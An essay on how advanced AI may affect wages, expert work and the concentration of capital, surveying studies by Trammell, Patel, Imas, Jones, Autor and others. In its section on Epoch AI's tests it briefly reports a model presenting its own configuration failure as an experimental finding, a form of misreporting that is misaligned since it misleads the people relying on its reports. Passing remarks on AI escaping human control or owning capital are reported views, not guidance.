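People who say they prefer human work do not always pay more for it. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of survey respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a person. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) finds that people rate creative writing lower when they think AI wrote it or helped to write it, because it seems less authentic, and that attempts to remove this effect failed. However, *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) reports an experiment with 654 participants in which the choices had real consequences. Participants, including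 those who said they preferred human authors, were willing to pay as much for writing labelled as AI-made as for writing labelled as human.

The value people place on human work also depends on what they compare it with. Columbia Business School describes older experiments using pictures that most people could not correctly identify as human or AI work. In one exercise, people valued art labelled as AI-made 62% less. But a human label raised a picture's value only when people saw it beside AI art. If the same is true of services, a hotel might be able to charge extra for human receptionists only after its competitors had installed machines.

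In some markets, buyers have readily switched to machine-made products. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compared activity in an online image marketplace before and after it admitted labelled AI-generated pictures. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the study found that buyers treated the AI images as substitutes for human-made ones and were better off as a result. A firm that needs a picture for a brochure probably doesn't care who made it.

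A preference for human work also doesn't help human workers if buyers can't recognise that work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyses a test in which 11,123 people tried to tell 24 human-made pictures from 26 AI-made ones. The two pictures people most often named as their favourites were AI-made. Even the people with the lowest opinion of AI art tended to pick AI-made favourites. People who loved an AI picture tended to think a human had made it.

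Dishonest sellers could pass off machine work as human and charge the premium. Trustworthy labels would help, though customers who meet the worker in person hardly need them, at least until robots can pass for people. That is a reason to expect the premium to last longer in care or hospitality than in illustration. But these experiments all concern art or writing, so they don't show how large the premium for a human nurse or teacher would be.

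### Wanting company and paying for it

The technology writer Ben Thompson accepts that AI might be able to do all of today's jobs, but he is optimistic about human work because he thinks people will still want connection with other people. He argues that this would create a market for labour that is valued because a human does it. On this view, a barista could keep her regulars even if a machine made better coffee, because they come in to talk to her.

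The Economic Innovation Group makes a similar argument about the "human touch", pointing out that people still do many jobs that technology could have automated long ago. Plenty of restaurants still employ waiters, for example, even though customers could order from a tablet. This is good evidence that demand for human service can survive cheap substitutes, but weaker evidence that it would survive better ones. A future machine might remember a customer's birthday and make him laugh, which a tablet can't do.

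The best reply to Thompson is that we get most of our human connection free, from family and friends. If machines gave people more leisure, people might spend it together without paying anyone. A lonely person usually wants a friend, and a paid companion is a poor replacement. Thompson could be right about human nature and still overestimate how much paid work it will create.

Patel adds that only people want a human barista. When a machine-run mine buys trucks from a machine-run factory, neither has any reason to pay for human contact, so this part of the economy could grow without hiring anyone. If two thirds of output went into building more machines, and people spent half of the remaining third on human work, labour would get only a sixth of national income, though wages could still be good if output had grown enough. The 99% in Trammell's example is a share of consumer spending, so labour's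 share of the whole economy would be smaller if much of its output went into new machines.

### The data that would settle the question

Imas and Trammell disagree about quantities that economists could partly measure but mostly haven't. Imas told Patel that he wants conjoint studies, in which people choose between versions of a product and researchers infer how much they value each feature. For example, patients might choose between a £20 appointment run entirely by machines and a £35 one in which a doctor delivers the diagnosis. By varying the price and the doctor's task, researchers could learn which parts of the job patients want a person to do.

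Abel and Johnson's results suggest that such studies should use real payments where possible. Heinrich (2026) registered plans in *Valuing AI Art* to auction artworks and mugs with poems on them, varying whether bidders were told that the work was by a human or an AI. Researchers could auction haircuts or tutoring sessions in the same way if a machine could do the job well enough to compete.

Measuring how the premium changes as people get richer would be even more useful. If a family's income rises tenfold and its spending on human teaching does too, teachers keep their share of its budget. If that spending only triples, their share falls by 70%. Researchers would also need to repeat the measurement as machines improved, since parents who pay extra to avoid a clumsy tutoring program might not pay to avoid an excellent one.

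Taxis could provide an early test. In cities where driverless taxis become as cheap, quick and easy to find as taxis with drivers, fares and bookings would show how many passengers will pay for a human driver. Trammell's argument about time implies that most would not, unless they valued the driver's company more than having the car to themselves.

None of this would show how much people will spend on products that do not exist yet. To learn that, economists would have to keep tracking where new spending goes and which tasks people still do. Imas says that O*NET, the American database of the tasks in each occupation, is poor and rarely updated. His view on human work would look much stronger if spending on human services kept pace with spending on new machine-made products for many years after machines could do the work equally well. If people turned to the new products instead, as they did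 with soda, Trammell would probably be right.

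## Jobs when expert work is cheap

Machines may supply cheap expert thinking long before they can do everything else. A clinic could then get a diagnosis for pennies, but it would still have to pay for nurses, scanners and rooms, and someone would still have to answer for mistakes. During this period, people's earnings would depend on which of the remaining scarce inputs only people can supply, and on how much more of a service customers buy when its price falls.

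### How close it is

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. These horizons were about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on harder tasks with checkable answers.

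The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so an estimated horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

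A model that succeeds half the time is far more useful where failures are easy to spot. If automatic tests can check a program, a firm can run the model five times and have a 97% chance of at least one success, provided the attempts fail independently. A firm that wants a research plan has no such test, so it must pay somebody to read all five plans.

METR's own results differ in the same way. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works in mathematics and coding but is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

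Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own office work, grading them by the standard it sets for staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models in the experiment. In November Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task.

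When a model meets 82% of the requirements, a person still has to find and fix the errors, so the model has done less than 82% of the job. But Hong and colleagues had already dropped basic charts from the test, because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right the first time and Epoch now partly automates making them.

Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) illustrate Epoch AI's estimate of a 13-fold yearly fall in cost. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by 66% a quarter when that level is new, and by 32% a quarter two years later. One reader objected that these figures cover only the price of thinking, and that anyone buying finished work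 also pays for retries and for a person to sign it off. The reader expected the price of finished work to fall much more slowly, which fits what happened at Epoch.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) concludes that AI is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He adds that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

### What a 99% price cut does

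Suppose a clinic visit costs £100, of which £40 pays for the doctor's expertise and £60 for nurses, rooms and equipment. If AI cuts the price of the expertise by 99%, that part costs 40 pence and the visit costs £60.40. Another 99% cut would save less than 40 pence. However cheap the AI becomes, the cost of a visit can't fall by more than 40% unless the nurses, rooms or equipment get cheaper too. These are now the bottleneck, and make up more than 99% of the cost.

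This assumes the clinic keeps using the same amount of everything at the same prices. It might instead use cheap expertise to work out how to see patients in half the space, which would bring the cost below £60. But cheaper visits should also attract more patients. If the extra demand pushed up nurses' pay, rents and equipment prices by 20%, those costs would rise to £72 and the visit would cost £72.40. Nurses and landlords would then get part of what patients might have saved.

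### The weak-links model

Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They assume that production consists of many tasks, each done by people or by machines, and that doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another (the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one). Tasks are then like links in a chain, where the weak ones limit the strength of the whole. They also assume that machines improve faster than people, and that automation gradually reaches more tasks, in research as well as in making goods.

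A much simpler version, with only two kinds of work and an elasticity of one half, looks like this:

1/*Y* = 0.4/*X* + 0.6/*Z*

Here *Y* is output, *X* is the amount of expert work and *Z* is the amount of everything else. All three start at 1. If AI raises *X* to 100, output rises to 1.66, and even unlimited expert work would raise it only to 1.67. But the limit is sensitive to the elasticity.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times as much expert work | Output with unlimited expert work |
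|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 3.59 | 7.72 |
| 1 | 6.31 | No limit |

Weak links slow growth, but they benefit the people who do the remaining work. With an elasticity of one half and 100 times as much expert work, an extra hour of the remaining work becomes about 2.7 times as valuable. Former experts could share in this gain if they retrained. As long as AI expertise stayed plentiful, output would grow almost in proportion to the number of people doing the remaining tasks, so the retrained experts would hardly lower anyone's pay.

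Jones and Tonetti estimate that in the American industries they study, machines' productivity has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation has therefore been useful mainly because it moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. In their projection, growth speeds up for the next 75 years, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

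Those figures depend on machines taking over tasks gradually, at a pace Jones and Tonetti set using the historical record. Binder instead starts from machines that can already do nearly everything, which leaves few weak links. In Restrepo's model, too, compute eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. Bottleneck work raises people's pay only while machines can't supply it, so pay depends heavily on which tasks stay human. Economists have proposed several such tasks.

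### Checking the work

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Christian Catalini and his co-authors expect checking to become the scarce input. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, but the cost of verifying the result depends on people's limited time and experience. They conclude, in a passage Clark quotes in *Import AI 447*, that growth is then limited by "human verification bandwidth", meaning people's capacity to validate results, audit what AI agents do and take responsibility.

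Suppose AI drafts a contract for 10 pence and a lawyer charges £100 to check it. Nearly all the cost is now the lawyer, so making the drafting free would save the client only another 10 pence. The client could skip the check, but might not discover a bad clause until there was a dispute. Catalini and his co-authors warn of a "Hollow Economy", in which AI agents produce a lot of output that scores well on what people measure but does not give them what they wanted.

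AI could do some of the checking too. Catalini and his co-authors accept that automation removes the wage premium from anything people can measure, which would include checking whether a program passes its tests. They expect people to keep the checks that are hard to measure, such as whether a contract does what the client had in mind. Some evidence supports them for now, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious flaw when checking work. Later models may not have this flaw, and Clark thought the formal economics in Catalini's paper did little to support its ideas.

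Verification also depends on a supply of skilled people that may shrink. People learn to spot a bad contract by drafting contracts as juniors, and employers may hire fewer juniors when AI can do the drafting. The paper proposes using AI to generate practice cases and provide coaching in place of the lost experience.

### Coordinating people and agents

In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) point out that most tests measure one AI working alone, whereas firms compete as organisations. They distinguish competence (skill at individual tasks) from coordination (the ability of agents to work together). All three work at Google DeepMind, which Legg co-founded.

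*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), the working paper behind the essay, models an economy of 14 people. Six are coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six are writers with the opposite scores. The other two are coordinators, who score only 1 at both but help everyone else work together. Coders earn nearly three times as much by teaming up with writers as they would alone. With a coordinator, the best size for a firm is seven people. Two such firms produce 182 units in total, but a single firm of 14 would produce only 175.7, because larger teams are harder to run.

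The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 gives the pay figures once AI arrives, in 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026).

| | Pay of coders and writers | Pay of coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI matches the average person working alone | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI beats every specialist but still coordinates poorly | 0.39 | 0.48 |

When AI only matches the average person, all 14 people keep their jobs, but coders and writers lose 30% of their pay. They were well paid because nobody could copy them. Firms can now rent as many copies of the AI as they like, so the price of computing limits what they will pay a specialist. Imas therefore expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment, so steady employment figures are weak evidence that AI has had no effect.

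Once AI outperforms every specialist, the coordinators earn more than the coders, but the coordinators' pay has still fallen by 80%. The same AI would also make code and writing cheaper to buy, which may offset some of that loss.

AI agents still work together badly. According to 新智元, teams of agents fail 41% to 87% of the time on common workflow tests, and adding agents made results 39% to 70% worse on tasks whose steps must be done in order. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so running more of them adds capacity but no new strengths. People's strengths vary more, and in a test of 100 people across six subjects, pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs.

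Imas and colleagues think AI could learn to coordinate, and that the effect might be sudden. In their model, when coordination is below a threshold of one, output per member eventually falls as a team grows, and an all-AI firm works best with about seven copies. Above the threshold, each new member raises output per head, so one very large AI firm could take over the market. Comparable measurements for real AI teams run from 0.48 to 0.68, all below the threshold. If competence rises while coordination stays just below one, human specialists leave mixed teams gradually. If coordination rises instead, all 12 specialists in the model keep their jobs for a while and then lose them at the same time.

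### Judgment and directing AI

David Autor stresses judgment, especially in work that involves dealing with people. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), he argues that AI could help people with some training make decisions that now belong to highly paid experts. One of his examples is nurse practitioners, who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors once did. With AI advice, they might take on harder cases, while still examining the patient and deciding which advice fits. Some patients would also pay for the human contact.

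Autor answers the worry that AI will do the judging too by arguing that tools usually extend expertise rather than replace it. His example is a chainsaw, which is very useful to someone with training and dangerous to someone without. He presents this as a possibility, not a forecast. The comparison seems weakest on judgment, where he needs it most, because a chainsaw can't recommend which tree to cut down, whereas AI will readily recommend a treatment. If its recommendations became reliably better than the nurse's, patients would do worse whenever she overruled the AI. Her judgment would then matter mainly when she had noticed something the AI had no access to.

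Narayanan expects the jobs of the future to be "radically different". He and Kapoor predicted in their original essay on AI as a normal technology that people would spend more and more of their working time controlling AI, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to running machines. People would specify what AI should do, watch it and step in when necessary. Narayanan advises people to build skills that complement AI, including taste and judgment, and hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of people and machines.

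Whether AI will direct other AI depends partly on its ability, and Narayanan takes the possibility of self-improving AI seriously. But he thinks it also depends on what people choose, and he wants his fellow researchers to set clear boundaries instead of accepting that AI will do much of their work. A rule that a person must approve every loan, for example, would still apply however good the software gets. But it might protect only the job of signing forms that a computer has already checked.

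Narayanan contrasts his advice with the view, which he says is common in Silicon Valley, that people should get rich quickly before their skills become worthless. He argues that if AI amplifies human abilities, people who act on that view will have missed the best time in history to learn. But someone who spends five years acquiring a skill that AI then matches will have given up savings without getting higher pay.

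### Whether experts' jobs grow or shrink

Checking or directing a piece of work usually takes less time than doing it. The number of experts employed therefore depends on how much more work customers order when it gets cheaper. If AI cuts the expert time needed for each project by 80%, customers have to order five times as many projects to keep the experts as busy as before.

The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which sales rise for each 1% fall in price. The table shows experts' total hours as a percentage of their previous level. It assumes that their hourly pay stays the same, the AI costs almost nothing and customers get the full saving.

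| Price elasticity of demand | Experts are the whole cost, so the price falls 80% | Experts are 40% of the cost, so the price falls 32% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 24% |
| 1 | 100% | 29% |
| 2 | 500% | 43% |

With the same AI and equally keen customers, experts' total hours could rise fivefold or fall by more than half. In the clinic, the bottleneck that supports nurses' pay hurts doctors. Nurses and rooms keep the price of a visit high, so patients don't come often enough to replace the work doctors lose. Freelance translators are more likely to gain work as translation gets cheaper, because their time is nearly the whole cost.

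Customers may buy much more when prices first fall, but respond less to later cuts. The economist James Bessen has found that machines eliminated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in nineteenth-century America, yet the number of weavers grew. Most people owned few clothes, so they bought many more as cloth got cheaper. By the twentieth century they had plenty, so further price cuts raised sales less and weaving jobs disappeared. Among expert services, demand for medical advice might well grow fivefold, but demand for tax returns is unlikely to.

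Higher demand also helps experts only if each task still needs some of their time. If AI could make acceptable charts without any checking, Epoch could order a million of them without creating any work for designers.

### Losing a premium and gaining an ability

Even if the total amount of work doesn't fall, different people may do it. Suppose a solicitor charges £120 to write a will, which takes her an hour, and a paralegal earns £30 an hour but isn't skilled enough to write one. AI then enables the paralegal to write an equally good will in two hours, at a cost of £60. The solicitor can still find work writing wills, but only if she charges about £60. She is as skilled as before, and has lost only the premium she earned because few people could write wills. Clients gain, and the paralegal may too if demand for paralegals rises.

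In *Expertise*, Autor and Neil Thompson found this pattern in four decades of American data. Where automation removed an occupation's expert tasks, pay fell and employment rose, because people with less training could now do the job. Where it removed the simpler tasks, pay rose and employment fell, because fewer people were qualified for the remaining work. An occupation can therefore add jobs while its existing workers earn less, and employment statistics alone would make those workers seem better off.

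AI doesn't give every beginner an expert's ability. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems customer-support staff solved per hour by about 15% on average, and by roughly a third for the least experienced. Clark describes an experiment with harder biology tasks, in which novices using 2025 models got over 17% of the answers right, compared with about 5% for novices who had only the internet. The novices using AI were still wrong about five times out of six, which is too often for any laboratory to hire them, especially if they can't tell which answers are wrong.

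Better models should raise that score, but they could also make the novice unnecessary. The paralegal gains as long as the AI needs her help to write a good will. If a later version can write one alone for a few pence, clients will have little reason to pay her £60 or the solicitor £120.

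## Ownership and markets if capital can replace labour

When software writes a will for a few pence, the money that used to pay the solicitor either stays with the client or goes to whoever owns the software and the computers it runs on. If this happened in every kind of work, nearly all income would come from owning things. The economy might still look like capitalism, since prices, companies and stock markets could survive. But most people now take part in capitalism mainly by selling their work, and people who owned nothing would have little else to sell.

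In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) ask what would happen to inequality if capital could replace labour. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate over generations, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. They think his argument was wrong about the past but will probably hold in the future.

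Their argument depends on four premises. The first is that machines become able to replace people in making nearly everything. The second is that owners can then keep adding machines without running short of workers, so investment no longer pushes profits down and wages up. The third is that the profits go mainly to people who already own a lot and save most of what they earn. The fourth is that the law keeps protecting what these people own. If all four hold and governments don't redistribute wealth, inequality keeps growing, and "approximately everything" eventually belongs to the people who were richest when the change came, or to their heirs.

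The premise about machines requires only that they be plentiful and able to make every product or a close substitute for it. People might still work, perhaps for very high wages. The premise would fail if people spent much of their money on human-intrinsic goods, a possibility Trammell examined in his later Forethought essay.

### Why saving has helped workers

When owners accumulate equipment faster than the workforce grows, each piece earns less, because a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Employers then compete for the people who can use the equipment. Trammell and Patel compare the owners to people who own wells in a desert. Anyone who digs another well earns more, but if they all keep digging until water is plentiful, its price collapses and their combined income falls.

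Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ. When capital per worker grows by a factor of *K*/*L*, the ratio of capital's income to labour's changes by the factor

(*K*/*L*)<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>

This follows from a standard production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) also uses a function of this kind. If capital per worker grows tenfold, owners have ten times as much capital to rent out for each worker, but the rent on each unit falls by a factor of 10<sup>1/σ</sup> relative to the wage.

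Suppose capital starts with a third of income, and the amount of capital per worker then grows tenfold. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 0.6, the rent on each unit of capital falls 46-fold relative to the wage, and capital's share of income drops to about 10%. If σ is 2, the relative rent falls only about threefold, and capital's share rises to about 61%.

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share after capital per worker grows 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
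|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1.25 | 44% | 56% | 67% |
| 2 | 61% | 83% | 94% |

If technology stays the same, a tenfold increase in capital raises wages whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.6 or 2. At 0.6, wages more than double, while owners' total income falls by more than half. Wages rise by 72% with an elasticity of 2, but owners' income rises more than fivefold.

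### What past estimates can show

The economist Brian Albrecht objects in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that most estimates of the elasticity are well below one. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), for example, cites a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States. Trammell and Patel agree about the past, and they reject Piketty's account of history partly because a review of 2,419 estimates reached a similar conclusion. They also point out that easy substitution should have made growth accelerate, as it does in Nordhaus's model, but growth in the leading economies has been fairly steady for centuries.

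Their case therefore depends on AI being different from earlier machines. The recent rise in capital's share of income is poor evidence of such a difference. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites research by Matthew Rognlie that attributes much of the measured rise to housing and firms' markups over costs.

Direct evidence about AI is contradictory. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers at firms that develop AI, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The estimate is about 2.6 when the input is raw compute, but about zero when it is the number of frontier-scale experiments the compute can run. An elasticity of zero means that extra experiments are no use without extra researchers. The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages,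 while the cost of each frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Neither estimate measures how well machines could replace workers in other jobs, such as nurses or builders.

Albrecht also objects that, even if the elasticity rose above one, capital's share could rise a long way and then stop. People add machines only while a machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for delaying consumption.

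Suppose an economy's capital is worth three years of output and receives a third of income, so it earns about 11% a year before depreciation. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 2 and technology doesn't change, this return falls as capital accumulates, but never below 3.7%. If capital loses 5% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return after that loss, accumulation stops when the return before depreciation reaches 8%. By then capital per worker has roughly tripled, but capital's share of income is only 46%.

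For capital to accumulate forever, machines would have to become more productive as well as better at replacing people. But rapid progress also makes machines obsolete sooner. Albrecht suggests that advanced AI hardware could lose 30% of its value a year, so investors would need a return of about 33%. In the example, capital would have to become about nine times as productive to guarantee that return no matter how much capital had accumulated.

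Binder's self-copying economy would easily meet this requirement, since doubling every year implies a return of around 100%. It would no longer do so once land or materials ran short, as Albrecht's objection predicts. That would not necessarily help workers. Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to go to the owners of land and other natural resources once people have filled the world with solar panels and robot factories. Albrecht is right that a capital share of 100% is an extreme case, but inequality is a worry even at lower shares. If capital's share stopped at 80%, labour's would still have fallen from two thirds to a fifth.

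### Who would collect the income

As capital's share of income rose, income inequality would come to resemble wealth inequality. Economists often measure both with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. The highest recorded income Gini for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

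Even a forecast of 0.75 may be too low, because automation would add least to the value of the assets that ordinary families own. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a modest house doesn't help make chips or robots. Company shares would gain more, but the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. Many of the fastest-growing companies are private, so most people can't buy shares in them.

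Relative wealth gaps might stop widening if everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an earlier argument that if everybody has equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate and the relative gaps from before the singularity become permanent.

Trammell and Patel expect wealth gaps to grow because people do not save equally. If two people each have £1 million earning 30% a year, and one reinvests 90% of the income while the other reinvests half, the first will be nearly 20 times as rich as the second after 30 years. Today, someone who has spent the family fortune can get a job, and someone without a fortune can found a company. In the economy Trammell and Patel describe, a family that had spent its capital would have almost no way to earn it back, and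 new companies would come from AI systems that the rich already owned.

The same reasoning applies to countries. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, largely by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive. If investors no longer needed workers, this growth would slow or stop. Some poor countries have oil or minerals, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

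Imas is less sure that the owners of AI will keep most of the gains. He told Patel that AI could be like electricity, which everybody uses but which gave power companies little political influence because most of the benefit went to their customers. It could also be like social media, where the platforms kept the profits. If open models stay only a few months behind the best closed ones, electricity looks like the better comparison, and anyone with shares in a broad range of companies would benefit. Trammell added that, leaving out the smallest companies, private firms make up well under 20% of the total value of American companies, so index funds still cover most of the market. That is encouraging for people with savings, but about 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

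History also gives a reason to doubt that today's owners of capital would keep their position. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) points out that landed aristocrats had most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, yet industrialists overtook them within 100 to 200 years. Most of the new wealth, which came from factories and railways, went to newcomers. If established owners lost half their share of the economy in each round of growth, they would have 0.1% of it after ten rounds.

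Trammell and Patel answer that those newcomers were people, whereas the entrepreneurs of an automated economy would be machines with owners. The 2024 essay predicts that some AI systems will act independently and build up capital of their own. The historical comparison therefore counts against Trammell and Patel's argument only if AI systems can own property, or control it so completely that legal ownership hardly matters.

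### The proposed capital tax

Trammell and Patel conclude that governments could prevent extreme inequality only through a global tax on capital, or at least on the income from it, with much higher rates for the rich. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily. People seem to care less about money they leave to heirs than about money they will spend themselves, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing people while they are alive.

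The tax would have to be global because capital can move. If an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax, she can reinvest all her profits in the other. At a 5% annual return, it would take her around a decade to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the other, but at 100% it would take less than a year. Robot factories also would not need a local workforce, so she could build them almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or in space.

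Albrecht doubts that the tax would help workers while the economy still needed them. If savers insist on earning 4% after tax and the government takes half, an investment has to earn 8% before tax. A factory that would earn 6% doesn't get built, and the people who would have worked there earn less somewhere else. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing. He sees a contradiction in Trammell and Patel's account, because the fast, mobile investment that makes inequality explode would also make capital hard to tax.

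His objection is strongest for the transition, but it is about wages, and a government could give the tax revenue to workers. They would be better off if the payments exceeded the pay they lost, which becomes more likely as wages become a smaller share of income. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, because growth in an automated economy depends on saving.

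In a note they added in January 2026, they describe a less wasteful alternative, taxing all consumption at one rate and returning the money in equal payments. Such a tax does not discourage saving, since people pay the same rate whenever they spend. Trammell suggested to Patel that governments could use the revenue to buy company shares and give them to everyone. But a single rate would still let the biggest savers own a growing fraction of the economy, which matters if wealth brings political power.

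### Property and human control

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson doubts that AI with "fantastic capabilities" would remain under human control and still obey the property laws of 2025. He thinks it is more likely to escape that control. If it doesn't, he expects abundance to change people's ideas about property considerably.

Trammell and Patel could reply that their forecast is conditional, since the richest families keep their lead only if AI makes the world more stable than it has been. A society that rewrote its property laws to share the wealth would also be doing roughly what they recommend. But this reply makes the forecast less informative, because it describes fortunes that compound for generations, and few property systems have lasted that long, even without machines more intelligent than the people enforcing the laws.

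In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) lists assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave implicit. They assume that people survive, remain the main owners of capital, and still invest sensibly even though AI systems are far cleverer than they are. They also assume that the law respects private property at any scale and that a government people control can collect taxes. Mowshowitz grants that the conclusion follows from these premises, and calls it "basic math". But he sees no reason to expect the premises to hold, and argues that if they fail, inequality among people may be the wrong thing to worry about.

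Mowshowitz expects that if AI systems are allowed to own property, those that invest best will end up with nearly all of it. If they are not allowed to, they will have difficulty trading and making contracts, even though they do most of the economy's work. Trammell and Patel discuss charitable trusts that grow forever, but not AI systems that do the same.

Economists can model part of this objection. Growiec and colleagues observe that income going to independent AI systems affects a country's own people in the same way as income going to foreigners. Suppose capital receives 95% of income, and AI systems that nobody controls own nine tenths of the capital. People then get 14.5% of output, and in total they are richer than before if output has grown more than sevenfold. However, the model assumes that the AI systems let people keep what they own.

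Trammell and Patel discuss how citizens might keep control of the state once it no longer needs their work. They suggest that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that destructive power might remain widespread. They compare the problem to physical fitness, which people once got from their work and now get from the gym. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit replies that he expects people's share of useful military power to fall to zero along with their share of capital, and Mowshowitz endorses this reply. Trammell and Patel say a solution should be possible "with some imagination" but don't propose one, and this is the least developed part of their essay.

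### Models that leave everything else unchanged

Some critics think most economic research on advanced AI has the same problem. A typical model changes one thing, such as the elasticity of substitution, and keeps today's agents, institutions and property rules. It assumes that people are the only consumers, that their wants are their own, that workers and machines are separate categories, and that courts enforce contracts.

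Advanced AI could upset any of these assumptions. A system that learns new jobs and makes its own decisions resembles a worker, but its owner can copy it like software. If it is much cleverer than its users, it might change what they want about as easily as parents change what a five-year-old wants. Economists could then no longer judge an outcome by whether people got what they chose. Economists who assume secure property are also assuming something about who controls the police and the army.

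If a forecast depends on ten independent assumptions and each has a 60% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is about 0.6%.

Economists can fairly answthat few conclusions need all ten assumptions. If machines can do all the work and keep multiplying, labour's share will probably fall whether people or AI systems own the machines. But the forecast that today's rich families will own nearly everything depends heavily on who is allowed to own what. Writing out a model is a good way to find out which assumptions a conclusion needs.

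Imas gave Patel the example of a widely read scenario from Citrini in which AI causes mass layoffs and the economy shrinks. For the economy to shrink, the owners of AI, who would receive the income that workers lost, would have to run out of things they wanted to buy and also stop investing. That is hard to believe when AI offers such good investments. Imas therefore used the model to reject the prediction of a shrinking economy without rejecting the prediction of layoffs.

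This defence works only if readers hear the conditions along with the conclusion. Trammell and Patel's policy advice depends on assumptions about both technology and who controls the machines. They mostly state their assumptions about technology, but they say much less about control.

### Parts of capitalism that could change separately

Today's rich countries combine wages, private ownership, prices and competing firms, but an economy can have some of these without the others. Wage income could almost disappear while ownership stayed private, as Trammell and Patel expect. Whether most people were then poor or comfortable would depend on how widely ownership was spread. If every citizen received shares at birth, nobody would need a job, and the economy would still be capitalist by most definitions.

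Imas prefers shares to a government cheque because people who depend on a cheque are at the mercy of whoever is in power. But the government would have to choose which companies' shares to give out, and it might pick the wrong ones. A government determined to stop the cheques might also confiscate the shares.

Private ownership could end while prices and competition remained. Trammell and Patel describe an economy in which the state owns all the capital, but AI entrepreneurs run rival businesses, try new products and respond to local prices. Citizens receive money and decide what to buy. No central planner has to work out how many shoes to make, which communist governments persistently struggled to do.

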